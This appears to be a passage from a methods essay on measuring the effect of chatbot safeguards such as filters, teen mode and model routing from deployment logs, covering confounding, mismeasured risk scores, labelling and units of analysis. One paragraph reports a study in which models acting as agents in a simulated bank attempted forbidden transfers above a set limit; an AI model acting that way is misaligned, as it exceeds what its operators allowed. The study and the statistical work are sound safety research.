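Now suppose that reviewers, rather than the classifier's flag, determined which conversations got the filter. They read each conversation, judged its risk correctly, and turned the filter on for 80% of the high-risk conversations and 20% of the rest. The log does not record their judgement, so the analyst matches on the flag instead. Everything else is as before, and the filter still has no effect.

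| | Flagged | Not flagged | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly high-risk, filter on | 94% | 50% | 80% |
| Truly high-risk, filter off | 50% | 6% | 20% |
| Harm per 1,000, filter on | 19.1 | 12.0 | 16.8 |
| Harm per 1,000, filter off | 12.0 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| On minus off | +7.1 | +7.1 | +9.6 |

Exact matching on the flag reduces the gap only from 9.6 to 7.1 harmful outcomes per 1,000 conversations. A flagged conversation with the filter on is almost certainly high-risk, because the classifier and the reviewer agree about it. A flagged conversation with the filter off is equally likely to be high-risk or not, because they disagree. The developer would conclude that the filter had added about seven harmful outcomes per 1,000 conversations, even though it had no effect.

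The remaining gap shrinks slowly as the flag improves.

| Share of flags that are right | Gap left after exact matching, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 9.6 |
| 80% | 7.1 |
| 90% | 4.5 |
| 95% | 2.6 |
| 99% | 0.6 |

Matching on the flag from a classifier that is right 90% of the time leaves almost half the bias, even though that accuracy would count as good for many purposes. A larger log would not remove this bias, because it would remain even in an infinitely large one.

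Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding*, give a formula for this bias. They have in mind a medical chatbot that sees only a patient's description of symptoms, when the doctors who chose past treatments also had test results. Let $T$ be the text or score and $X$ the full set of causes. At $T=t$ the bias is

$$\big(E[\mu_1(X)\mid D=1,t]-E[\mu_1(X)\mid t]\big)-\big(E[\mu_0(X)\mid D=0,t]-E[\mu_0(X)\mid t]\big).$$

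Each bracket is the average risk in one group minus the average risk of everyone with the same score. For the flagged conversations, the difference between the two brackets is $(19.1-16.8)-(12.0-16.8)=7.1$. The bias is zero if the score captures everything that affects harm, or if, apart from the score, the safeguard depends on nothing that affects harm.

Double robustness does not help, because the propensity and outcome models both condition on the flag, which is the wrong variable. In the example, the propensity score given the flag is exactly 0.68 for flagged conversations and 0.32 for the others, and the outcome models can match the harm rates in the table exactly. AIPW and bias-corrected matching still both return 7.1.

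Adjusting for an imperfect risk score can still be better than not adjusting. Veitch and colleagues simulated outcomes for real texts so that the text captured only part of the confounding. Adjustment worked less well as the text captured less of it, but the adjusted estimate was always closer to the truth than the unadjusted one. This gives a developer some reason to use a risk score rather than nothing, but it does not make the adjusted estimate trustworthy. Adjustment can also make the estimate worse if the score's errors differ between the on-group and the off-group.

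### How much bias a good measurement can leave

*How do causal assumptions work?*, a guide published in 2026, gives self-reported income as an example of the same problem. People misreport their income, so adjusting for the reported figure controls less of the confounding. Perrett and Kanopka (2026), in *Measurement Induced Confounding*, quantify the problem with a hypothetical study of whether college raises income. In that study, motivation is the only confounder, and a survey of 100 yes/no questions measures it.

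Perrett and Kanopka simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 people each and adjusted for motivation in three ways, using the total survey score, a statistical estimate of motivation from the answers, or all 100 answers as separate covariates. All three left bias, about 0.05 standard deviations with regression and 0.10 to 0.13 with inverse-probability weighting. Even the smaller error is, by a rough calculation, a third of the true effect. The 95% intervals also contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. All the relationships in the simulation were simple, and a 100-question survey measures motivation fairly precisely, so a risk score from one classifier could easily leave more bias.

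Perrett and Kanopka also tested these adjustments against a real experiment on maths training. Researchers asked participants whether they would prefer maths or vocabulary training, then assigned them at random. Dropping everyone whose assignment differed from their preference leaves a dataset in which people appear to have chosen for themselves. In the full experiment, the estimated effect of maths training on a later test was 0.76 points. Regressions on the reduced dataset, adjusting for a 12-question maths pretest and several personal characteristics, gave estimates of 1.19 to 1.24, and none of their 95% intervals included 0.76. Weighting gave estimates of 0.99 to 1.19, with intervals wide enough to include 0.76.

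People who like maths choose maths training and also do better on the test, and a short pretest captures only part of their ability. Similarly, a predicted age or risk score captures only part of what a developer wants to adjust for. The correct answer in this experiment was known, and the usual adjustments were off by 30% to 63%, though one experiment cannot show how large the bias would be for a safeguard.

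### Scores computed after the safeguard acted

The finished transcript is the easiest text to score, but the safeguard has already changed it. Suppose a filter is on for a random half of conversations and works by keeping them calm, which cuts the share that escalate from 40% to 20%. The harm rate is 20 per 1,000 in conversations that escalate and 5 per 1,000 in those that do not. The overall rate is therefore 11 per 1,000 with the filter off and 8 with it on, and the plain difference of −3 is the true effect. An analyst who matches on a score that reflects escalation compares calm conversations with calm ones and escalated conversations with escalated ones. The estimated effect is then zero, because matching has removed the improvement that the filter produced.

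Researchers sometimes want this kind of estimate. Veitch and colleagues studied how labelling a Reddit author as male or female affects a comment's popularity. An author's gender may also affect what they write, so adjusting for the text gives the direct effect of the label, excluding any effect through the writing. The formula is the same as for ordinary adjustment, but it estimates a different effect. Most safeguards prevent harm mainly by changing the conversation, so the direct effect leaves out most of what a developer wants to know.

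Matching on a transcript score can also make a filter appear to change harm when it does not. In the next example, the filter is again on for a random half of conversations, and half of all users are vulnerable in a way the log does not record. Harm is 20 per 1,000 for vulnerable users and 4 per 1,000 for others, whether the filter is on or off. The filter does reduce the share of conversations that escalate, from 60% to 40% for vulnerable users and from 20% to zero for others.

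| | Escalated | Stayed calm | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users, filter on | 100% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Vulnerable users, filter off | 75% | 33.3% | 50% |
| Harm per 1,000, filter on | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| Harm per 1,000, filter off | 16 | 9.3 | 12 |
| On minus off | +4 | +0.7 | 0 |

Without matching, the estimated effect is zero, which is correct. Matching on escalation gives an estimated increase of 1.7 per 1,000. Random assignment had made the groups comparable, but the matched groups differ because users whose conversations escalate despite the filter are more likely to be vulnerable than those whose conversations escalate without it.

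To avoid both errors, the analyst should score only text from before the safeguard could act. For teen mode, this is the account's history before the mode came on. For a filter on replies, it is the user's message and what came before it, provided the filter was not active earlier in the conversation. With message-level routing, a careful reply to the third message changes the fourth, so the fourth message's score is partly a result of the safeguard. The analyst can instead score the text before the first routed message and follow the rest of the conversation from there.

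The off-group needs a cut-off too. If the analyst scores on-cases from the three messages before the filter acted and off-cases from all thirty messages, the scores will differ even for identical users. When a trigger runs on all traffic, the natural cut-off in the off-group is the moment the trigger fired. Otherwise, the analyst can cut off each off-case at the same date or message number as the on-case it might match.

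### Embeddings as covariates

Matching on embeddings seems to spare the analyst from deciding in advance which features of a text matter. It still requires unconfoundedness, since a user's text may not reveal the relevant confounder, and it creates serious practical problems.

One problem with matching on embeddings is that even the nearest neighbour can be far away. A typical embedding from BERT, an older language model that many of these studies use, has 768 dimensions. If all of them varied independently, the nearest neighbour in a log of a million cases would, by the $N^{-1/k}$ rate, be at a distance of 0.98 on a scale where each dimension runs from 0 to 1, hardly closer than a case picked at random.

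Real embeddings are less spread out because their dimensions are strongly related. In *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025) estimated that 1,024-dimensional embeddings of chest X-rays vary in only about 12 independent directions. Twelve dimensions are far better than a thousand, but still too many for close matches, because the distance is about 0.3 and halving it would take 4,096 times as much data.

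The axes of an embedding are also arbitrary. Rotating it changes every coordinate but loses no information, so there is no reason to expect harm to depend on only a few coordinates. Schulte and colleagues tested how this affects machine-learning adjustment. They took 50,000 film reviews and simulated a treatment and an outcome that both depended on whether the review was positive. Double machine learning stayed biased with random forests and with lasso regression, which keeps only a few coordinates. Both methods treat coordinates one at a time. An ordinary linear model on all 768 coordinates gave unbiased estimates with good coverage. In a test on X-ray data with more complex confounding, a neural network did well and random forests again failed.

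The choice of distance affects matching in a similar way. The default in nnmatch divides each coordinate by its variance, so rotating the embedding can change which cases it matches. The Mahalanobis distance gives the same matches however the embedding is rotated or rescaled, but it gives the many directions unrelated to harm as much weight as those related to it.

The other problem is a lack of overlap. If a router sends messages showing acute distress to a more careful model, an embedding of the message will predict the router's decision almost perfectly. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study an extreme case in which the treatment is a property of the text itself, such as whether an email is polite, so adjusting for the whole text leaves no overlap.

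To fix this, they compress the text into two numbers, the predicted outcome with the treatment and the predicted outcome without it. This discards anything in the text that predicts only the treatment. They then estimate a propensity score from the two numbers and combine it with the outcome predictions, as AIPW does. They tested this on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, where the true effect was 1 or 0. Across eight set-ups, the outcome model alone gave an average bias between 0.08 and 0.56, and its nominal 95% intervals almost never contained the true effect. The two-number method reduced the bias to between 0.00 and 0.11, but its intervals contained the true effect only 57% to 87% of the time.

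A developer could match on these two predictions, or on predicted harm without the safeguard alone if the aim is the effect on the on-group. Matches would then be very close even in a modest log, but the developer would lose much of the protection that double robustness normally gives. If the outcome model leaves out a sign of risk in the text, the two predictions lack it too, and so does any propensity score estimated from them. Matching on predictions also can't restore overlap where the same risk both triggers the safeguard and causes harm. Gui and Veitch still require overlap given the two predictions, and an analyst can check whether it holds.

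Training the embedding for the task also helps. Veitch and colleagues adjusted BERT so that its embedding predicted both the treatment and the outcome, and compared it with simpler options on real texts with simulated outcomes. The table gives their estimates from the outcome model alone.

| Text representation | Reddit comments (true effect 1.00) | Computer-science papers (true effect 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
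| No adjustment | 1.24 | 0.14 |
| BERT embedding as supplied | −15.0 | −0.25 |
| Topic proportions | 1.20 | 0.07 |
| BERT trained on treatment and outcome | 1.07 | 0.07 |

The unmodified embedding was far worse than no adjustment, and even the trained version was not always an improvement. In a Reddit set-up with little confounding and noisy outcomes, the trained version gave 1.50, compared with 0.99 for the unadjusted estimate. To judge a safeguard, I would match on a few scores with a clear meaning, or on harm predicted by a model trained on separate cases, rather than directly on a general-purpose embedding. Either option gives closer matches that a reviewer can understand.

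### Labelling a sample by hand

The most dependable remedy for an inaccurate score is to measure the real thing for some of the cases. In the example with the 80%-accurate flag, reviewers could read a random sample of conversations and record the true risk of each. The analyst then computes three estimates: one from the whole log using the flag, and two from the sample, using the flag and the reviewers' labels. The corrected estimate is

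$$\hat\tau_{\text{flag, log}}+\big(\hat\tau_{\text{label, sample}}-\hat\tau_{\text{flag, sample}}\big).$$

If the estimate using the flag is +7.1 on the whole log and +7.5 on the sample, and the estimate using the labels is +0.6 on the sample, the corrected estimate is $7.1+(0.6-7.5)=+0.2$. The difference between the two sample estimates corrects for the bias from using the flag instead of the labels, and including the whole log makes the result more precise.

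Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a method of this kind for outcomes that a model has labelled. It replaces each label with

$$\tilde Y_i=\hat g_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i-\hat g_i),$$

where $\hat g_i$ is the predicted label, $R_i$ is 1 if an expert labelled case $i$ and 0 if not, $Y_i$ is the expert's label, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the analyst chose the case for labelling. The formula has the structure of AIPW, with one large advantage. The analyst sets $\pi_i$, so the correction is valid however biased the model's labels are.

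Their results show that label accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether estimates made from the labels are reliable. In one simulation with 90% accurate labels, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the truth only 40% of the time. On a real set of 500 texts, a language model identified misinformation with 78% accuracy. Estimating the share of misinformation directly from its labels gave an error of 9 percentage points, and the intervals contained the true share less than 1% of the time. With 100 expert labels, the corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its intervals contained the true share 96% of the time.

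Egami and colleagues designed the method for predicted outcomes, and they say it does not cover text used as a predictor. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) covers predicted covariates as well as predicted outcomes, and allows the analyst to label some kinds of case more often than others. Its confidence intervals come from a bootstrap, but the ordinary bootstrap fails for matching with a fixed number of matches, so an analyst who wants those intervals would do better to use AIPW for all three estimates.

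Unequal sampling helps when harm is rare. In the example, a random sample of 5,000 labelled conversations would include only about 60 that involve harm, which by a rough calculation would leave a margin of about ±4 per 1,000 on the correction. A developer can instead label every harmful conversation and a small random share of the others, then weight the labels using the known sampling probabilities. The reviewers must not know which conversations led to harm or had the filter on, and should read only the text from before the filter could act. Otherwise their labels would have the same fault as a transcript score.

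The labelled sample must also represent the unlabelled cases. *Causal Inference with Multiple Misclassified Exposures* (2026) extends its correction to mismeasured covariates on the condition that, among cases with equal recorded values, average outcomes are the same in the labelled and unlabelled samples. Random selection guarantees this, but convenient sources of labels usually don't. For example, ChatGPT users who verified their age are adults who wanted to leave teen mode enough to send a selfie, so we can't use their accounts to estimate how often the age model is wrong about everyone else.

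### Joint estimation and repeated scores

An analyst who knows how often a score is wrong can sometimes correct for it without any labelled cases in the log. In the flag example, 68% of the conversations with the filter on are flagged. If the flag is right 80% of the time and a share $p$ is truly high-risk, then

$$0.8\,p+0.2\,(1-p)=0.68,$$

so $p$ is 80%, which is correct. The same steps work for harm. Of every 1,000 conversations with the filter on, 16.8 involve harm, and 12.96 of these are flagged. If $h$ of the harmful conversations are truly high-risk, then $0.8h+0.2(16.8-h)=12.96$, which gives $h=16$. That is 16 harmful outcomes in 800 high-risk conversations, or 20 per 1,000. Repeating the calculation with the filter off also gives 20 per 1,000, and the false effect disappears.

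This correction assumes that the flag is wrong equally often with the filter on and off, and equally often in harmful and harmless conversations of the same true risk. The result also depends heavily on the assumed accuracy, since an analyst who assumed the flag was right 85% of the time would still report an increase of 3.5 per 1,000.

The joint estimation that Perrett and Kanopka propose applies the same idea when several measurements reflect one hidden trait. Let $\theta$ be the trait and $A_1,\dots,A_J$ the answers to the survey questions. For each person, the method fits

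$$p(\theta)\;\prod_{j=1}^{J}p(A_j\mid\theta)\;\;p(D\mid\theta)\;\;p(Y\mid\theta,D)$$

in a single step, averaging over all the values that $\theta$ could have. The pattern of answers shows how noisy the measurement is, and the estimated effect takes that noise into account. In the simulations, this method was unbiased and its 95% intervals contained the truth 95% of the time. In the maths-training data it gave 0.73, very close to the experiment's 0.76.

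The formula relies on strong assumptions. Perrett and Kanopka's version assumes linear relationships, which their simulated data also followed. No flexible version exists yet. The formula also assumes that the answers are unrelated once the trait is fixed. For a developer, the answers would be scores from several classifiers, and classifiers trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

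Shared errors undermine every method that relies on repeated scores. If three classifiers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, matching on the number of flags reduces the gap in the example from 7.1 to 3.8, but if all three make the same errors, the gap stays at 7.1. An analyst can't tell from the classifiers' agreement whether they share errors. Two classifiers with independent errors and 80% accuracy agree 68% of the time. If shared errors raised their agreement to 90%, an analyst who assumed independence would infer an accuracy of 95%, and the corrected estimate would still be +6.3.

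Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, obtain a repeated measurement without a second classifier. Their split-sample correction has four steps:

1. Split the texts at random into two halves.
2. For each text in one half, find the most similar text in the other.
3. Score both texts with the same model.
4. Use the similar text's score as an instrument for the text's own score in a regression of the outcome.

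If $\hat X_i$ is a text's own score and $\hat X_i'$ is the score of its neighbour, a similar text, then the estimated coefficient on the score is the covariance of $\hat X_i'$ with the outcome divided by the covariance of $\hat X_i'$ with $\hat X_i$. The two scores are related because similar texts have similar true values. If the errors in the two scores are independent, they drop out of both covariances.

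In simulations with 20,000 documents, a true coefficient of −2 and very noisy scores, the typical error was about 1.2 for ordinary regression and 0.33 for the corrected version. When the documents shared an error, the figures were 1.50 and 1.43, so the correction barely helped. Canen and Enamorado also re-examined a study of 544,000 speeches in German state parliaments, in which speeches on topics associated with women drew less applause. The correction made the estimated relationship 38% stronger.

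This method has limited use for judging a safeguard. It corrects the coefficient on the score, which a matched estimate doesn't have. It also removes only random error, such as variation between runs of the same model, and a classifier that always gives the same text the same score has none. If a classifier always misses a certain kind of coded language, the method still treats the classifier's average score as the truth.

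### Fixing the classifier and the text it reads

A developer should still use one fixed version of a classifier for all cases, because changing versions can create a false effect. Suppose a new version scores every text 0.1 higher than the old one, and harm without the safeguard rises by 20 per 1,000 for each unit of the old score. If the on-cases have new scores and the off-cases have old ones, an on-case at 0.6 will match an off-case with the same score but riskier text. A safeguard that does nothing would then seem to reduce harm by 2 per 1,000. No balance check would reveal the problem, because the matched scores would be equal.

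If the classifier is a language model, its prompt must stay fixed too. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that changes in context shifted a model's annotations by 69 to 85 points, and ambiguous definitions shifted them by 12 to 13. Errors this large are unlikely to be random, and the paper warns that they can exaggerate or even reverse an estimated relationship. When the score stands in for an unrecorded cause, an analyst can rescore all the stored text with one model version and one prompt. If the rule for switching on the safeguard used the score, the log must also keep the original scores.

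A risk score can be misleading because of its training data, even if its version never changes. If a filter already prevents most harm in conversations about fraud, a model trained to predict harm from those logs will give such conversations low risk scores. The analyst would then match them with conversations that would be safe even without the filter. Training the score only on cases without the safeguard avoids this, as long as those cases include enough conversations about fraud.

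Repeating the analysis with a different classifier is an easy further check. *RAW* (2026) estimates the effects of refusals from the logs of deployed chatbots, using model-assigned labels to identify the refusals. Relabelling the replies with WildGuard, an openly available classifier, left the overall pattern of positive and negative effects unchanged, but the two sets of labels were not completely independent because WildGuard had supplied some of the original ones. For a safeguard, a large change in the estimate would show that the result depends on the classifier, while a small change is weaker evidence because both classifiers may miss the same risks, which only a labelled sample can reveal.

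## How harm is counted, and in which unit

Errors in measuring harm can give a wrong answer even when the on-group and off-group are perfectly comparable. In most logs, the measure of harm is a label assigned by another model. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, produced 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour than the version released on 15 August 2025. The table gives these estimates with OpenAI's other figures for the same update.

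| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses, production traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in automated tests on hard cases | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Fall in clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

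The falls in failure rates on automated tests are calculated from the published pass rates, which rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania, for example. Language models graded those tests, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

OpenAI describes no comparison group for the production figures. It does not say whether the two versions answered similar users in the same weeks, so the falls may partly reflect changes in who used ChatGPT and what they asked. The figure for suicide and self-harm also includes the effects of other safeguards that OpenAI rolled out alongside the new model.

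The rate of undesired responses among sensitive conversations also depends on which conversations the developer detects. Suppose a detection system finds 100 severe conversations, and 20 of them get an undesired response. The developer then widens the system to include 100 milder conversations, of which two get an undesired response. The rate falls from 20% to 11%, although the chatbot has not changed.

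OpenAI says these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can substantially change the results. It accepts some false positives in order to detect a useful share of them. Expert labels also contain errors. Clinicians who rated responses as desirable or undesirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If each response has one right rating and clinicians err independently at the same rate, each clinician was right about 82% to 87% of the time.

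### Later measurements at OpenAI

A month later, OpenAI measured the same problems during A/B tests, which compare versions on randomly chosen users. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports the direction and statistical confidence of each result, but no rates. Compared with the October model, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly better on mental health, worse on emotional reliance and about the same on self-harm, all with low confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking appeared to improve on its predecessor in all three areas, but with high confidence only for emotional reliance.

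OpenAI attributes the wide error bars to the rarity of undesired responses and the small size of the tests. The tests compared whole model versions, so they don't isolate the effect of a safeguard. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model in offline tests but slightly better in live traffic. Both results could be right, because the offline tests use long, difficult conversations, while live traffic is mostly ordinary.

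OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long single conversations improved by a further 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. When the risk emerged across several conversations, the improvements on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. All four figures come from internal tests that imitate high-risk situations, so they do not measure how much harm fell in real use.

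Scores like these are also hard to track over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's policies, graders and datasets change, so scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. To measure a trend, a developer has to regrade the old responses with the current grader.

### False alarms when harm is rare

A classifier can be very accurate and still hide most of a safeguard's effect. Suppose 0.05% of responses are harmful with the safeguard off, and the safeguard halves that. The classifier flags 90% of harmful responses (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.9% of harmless ones (its specificity). Per million responses, this gives:

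| | Safeguard off | Safeguard on |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 500 | 250 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 450 | 225 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All flags | 1,450 | 1,225 |

With the safeguard off, only 31% of flags are correct, so a halving of harm appears as a fall of about 15% in flags. Matching can't correct this, because false alarms are equally common in both groups.

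The absolute difference is much closer to the truth. If $p$ is the share of responses that are harmful, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, the share flagged is

$$q = s\,p+(1-c)(1-p) = (1-c)+(s+c-1)\,p.$$

The false-alarm term $1-c$ is the same in both groups, so it cancels when we subtract one flag rate from the other. The difference in flag rates is the true difference in harm rates times $s+c-1$, which is 0.899 here, so flags fall by 225 per million when harm falls by 250. False alarms still add noise, so more data is needed. By the sample-size formula for a randomised comparison, detecting this halving takes about 94,000 responses per group with perfect labels and about 415,000 with these labels.

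An analyst could solve the equation for $p$ to recover the true rates, but this requires a very precise estimate of the specificity. If reviewers check 10,000 harmless responses and find that the classifier wrongly flagged 10, the 95% interval for that count runs from about 5 to 18. With the safeguard off, the true number of harmful responses per million could then be anywhere from zero to about 1,060.

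It is easier to have reviewers check a random sample of the flags in each group. They would find that about 31% are correct with the safeguard off and 18% with it on. Multiplying these shares by the total number of flags in each group gives 450 and 225 correct flags, so the count again falls by half.

### Harm that the safeguard makes harder to detect

Reviewing flagged conversations does not reveal the harm that the classifier missed. Suppose harm occurs in 10 of every 1,000 conversations whether the safeguard is on or off, but the classifier catches 80% of the harm when the safeguard is off and 50% when it is on. Recorded harm then falls from 8 to 5 per 1,000, and a safeguard that had no effect seems to have prevented more than a third of the harm.

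Let $s_{\text{on}}$ and $s_{\text{off}}$ be the sensitivities in the two groups, and $\mu_{\text{on}}$ and $\mu_{\text{off}}$ the true harm rates. If we ignore false alarms, the recorded difference is

$$s_{\text{on}}\mu_{\text{on}}-s_{\text{off}}\mu_{\text{off}} = s_{\text{on}}(\mu_{\text{on}}-\mu_{\text{off}})+(s_{\text{on}}-s_{\text{off}})\,\mu_{\text{off}}.$$

The first term, the real effect multiplied by the sensitivity, is zero here. The second term, the change in detection, is $-0.3\times10=-3$. Assigning the safeguard at random would not remove the second term, because the safeguard itself causes the change in detection.

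This can easily happen if a safeguard stops blunt requests and leaves the subtle ones. Ofcom cites a study which found that Instagram communities promoting eating disorders changed their language to get round the platform's measures. The error can also make a reduction look smaller than it was. If a teen mode monitors conversations more closely and raises detection from 50% to 80%, a true fall from 10 to 5 per 1,000 will look like a fall from 5 to 4.

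To measure missed harm, reviewers have to label unflagged responses from both groups. In the rare-harm example with the safeguard off, the classifier misses 50 harmful responses among nearly a million unflagged ones, so reviewers would have to read about 200,000 chosen at random to find ten harmful ones. Sampling more heavily from responses with middling classifier scores reduces the work, as long as the analyst weights each sampled response by the inverse of its sampling probability.

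A small check can be falsely reassuring. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that when language models stand in for survey participants, close agreement with human data in one setting does not rule out systematic errors in another.

### Ofcom's test of two classifiers

Ofcom tested how much the choice of classifier matters for hate speech. It used posts from Twitter and Gab that people had labelled to compare Google's Perspective API, the ready-made classifier that researchers use most often, with HateXplain, which academics had trained on similar data.

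| | Share of flags that were right | Share of hate speech found |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 79% | 13% |
| HateXplain | 78% | 78% |

A developer who reviewed only the flags would think the classifiers were equally good. The test favoured HateXplain, and Ofcom cautions that Perspective might do better on other data. But none of the studies Ofcom reviewed that used a ready-made classifier had checked how well it worked on the posts being studied.

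If a classifier misses the same share of harmful cases with the safeguard on and off, its low sensitivity leaves the percentage change intact but makes the change harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 per 1,000 takes about 47,000 cases per group with perfect labels, and about 360,000 per group with a classifier that finds 13% of the harm and raises no false alarms.

Perspective's errors also varied with the group that a post targeted. It was worse at separating hateful from normal posts about Hispanic people than about refugees. Uneven errors like these can distort an overall estimate as well as the estimates for segments. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 posts are hateful, with 5 aimed at each of two groups, and that a classifier finds 80% of those aimed at the first group and 20% of those aimed at the second. It records 5 hateful posts per 1,000. A safeguard that removes all hate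 speech against just one group halves the true total, but the recorded total falls by 80% if that is the first group and by 20% if it is the second.

### One classifier as both trigger and judge

The problem is worst when the same classifier triggers the safeguard and counts the harm. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 replies are harmful, and a classifier flags 8 of them along with 10 harmless ones. If a filter blocks every flagged reply, the harm measured by the classifier falls from 18 per 1,000 to zero, and that reduction wrongly includes the 10 harmless replies. Actual harm falls from 10 per 1,000 to 2, and the classifier can't recognise the remaining 2.

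A separate measure of harm avoids this, as long as it does not miss the same cases as the classifier. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. A classifier monitors users' messages for signs of suicide or self-injury and displays a banner with crisis resources. For the audit, a separate language model judged each conversation four times, and clinical psychologists reviewed those that the model had flagged but the classifier had not.

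Stamatis and colleagues found no case of suicide risk in which the user failed to get crisis resources, and three such cases of self-injury, which were 0.38% of the conversations the judge had flagged. They call this a lower bound because clinicians never saw harm that both models had missed. The audit measured whether users got crisis resources but did not measure what happened to them afterwards.

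The rule for choosing conversations to review changed during the audit. The judge made four attempts at each conversation, and one flag was enough to select any of the 10,000 conversations from September 2025, but three were needed for the 10,000 from December. The stricter rule alone could have reduced the number of failures found, so comparing the two months would not show whether Ash had become safer.

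### Attempted and completed harm

When a safeguard blocks harmful actions, the log may contain both attempts and completed actions. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports both for two older open models acting as agents in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. On tasks that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of cases when the bank blocked them, and completed them in 41% of cases when the bank let them through. Counting completed violations therefore gave a much lower estimate of how often the model attempted them.

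Completed harm is the right outcome for judging whether a safeguard protected people, while attempts matter for deciding whether the safeguard would be safe to remove. But a working safeguard can increase the number of attempts, because a blocked user or agent may try again. Recording whether a task included any attempt, rather than how many, avoids counting those retries as extra harm.

For a chatbot, even a completed harmful reply is only a step towards harm to a person. What the user does next is closer to that harm, but judging a safeguard by it still requires a comparison with similar chats without the safeguard. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, covers OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, in which nearly half of the teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes of a break reminder. OpenAI presented this as evidence that its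 measures were working. If 45% of similar chats would have stopped in those five minutes anyway, the reminder had almost no effect. A developer could measure the effect by randomly withholding some reminders.

### Message, conversation or user

OpenAI's prevalence figures also depend on the unit. Possible signs of emotional reliance appeared among 0.15% of weekly users but in 0.03% of messages. The choice of unit can reverse the apparent effect of a safeguard, as in this invented example.

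| | Safeguard off | Safeguard on |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Messages | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmful replies | 50 | 40 |
| Users with at least one harmful reply | 25 | 20 |
| Harmful replies per 1,000 messages | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The safeguard reduced the number of users who received a harmful reply by a fifth, but harm per message rose by 60%. This was because users with the safeguard on sent half as many messages, and most of the messages they no longer sent were harmless. The safeguard affects the number of messages, so that number is a poor denominator. The number of conversations is also a poor denominator if the safeguard leads people to start fewer of them.

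For a safeguard that covers a whole account, such as teen mode, I would measure harm per user over a fixed period. I would report both the share of users who received any harmful reply and the average number of such replies per user, because forty harmful replies to one person are a different problem from one to each of forty people.

The period for counting harm should begin when the safeguard starts working. Common Sense Media's testers received no timely alerts from parent-linked teen accounts. OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so most of the tests may have ended before the alerts were on. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked for long enough. A log that records only when a parent linked an account would not show whether alerts were on during the tests.

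### Why repeated messages do not add independent evidence

A log of a million messages may come from only 10,000 people, so treating the messages as independent usually makes the standard error too small. Copying each row of a log 100 times would cut the calculated standard error to a tenth without adding any information. Many similar messages from one user have the same effect to a lesser degree.

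If each user sends $m$ messages and the correlation between the outcomes of two messages from the same user is $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger than the independent formula gives by the factor

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 100 messages per user and a correlation of only 0.05 between messages from the same user, the variance is about 6 times what it would be if all messages were independent. A million messages are then equivalent to about 168,000 independent ones, and the correct standard error is 2.4 times the naive one. The problem is worse if a few heavy users send most of the messages.

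The simplest remedy is to combine each user's messages into one record and match users. An analyst who needs to keep messages separate can use the contributions $\hat\psi_i$ from the doubly robust estimate, add them up within each user and calculate

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u}\Big(\sum_{i\in u}(\hat\psi_i-\hat\tau)\Big)^2,$$

where $u$ runs over users and $N$ is the number of messages. Adding before squaring takes account of any tendency for a user's messages to err in the same direction. This formula needs many users, and it assumes that different users are independent. If a safeguard comes on for a whole school or region at once, the sums have to run over schools or regions instead.

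### When one case affects another

A larger standard error does not correct the bias from interference. Suppose a router assigns each message by coin toss to an ordinary or a careful model. A careful reply reduces harm immediately and also calms the user before the next message. The table gives harmful outcomes per 1,000 messages.

| | Previous reply ordinary | Previous reply careful |
|---|---|---|
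| Current reply ordinary | 10 | 6 |
| Current reply careful | 6 | 2 |

The average harm rate is 8 for ordinary replies and 4 for careful ones, so comparing messages gives an effect of −4. But after the first message, the rate is 10 in a conversation with only ordinary replies and 2 in one with only careful replies. Using the careful model throughout therefore has an effect of −8, twice what the message-level comparison shows. Assigning whole conversations to one model or the other would measure the full effect.

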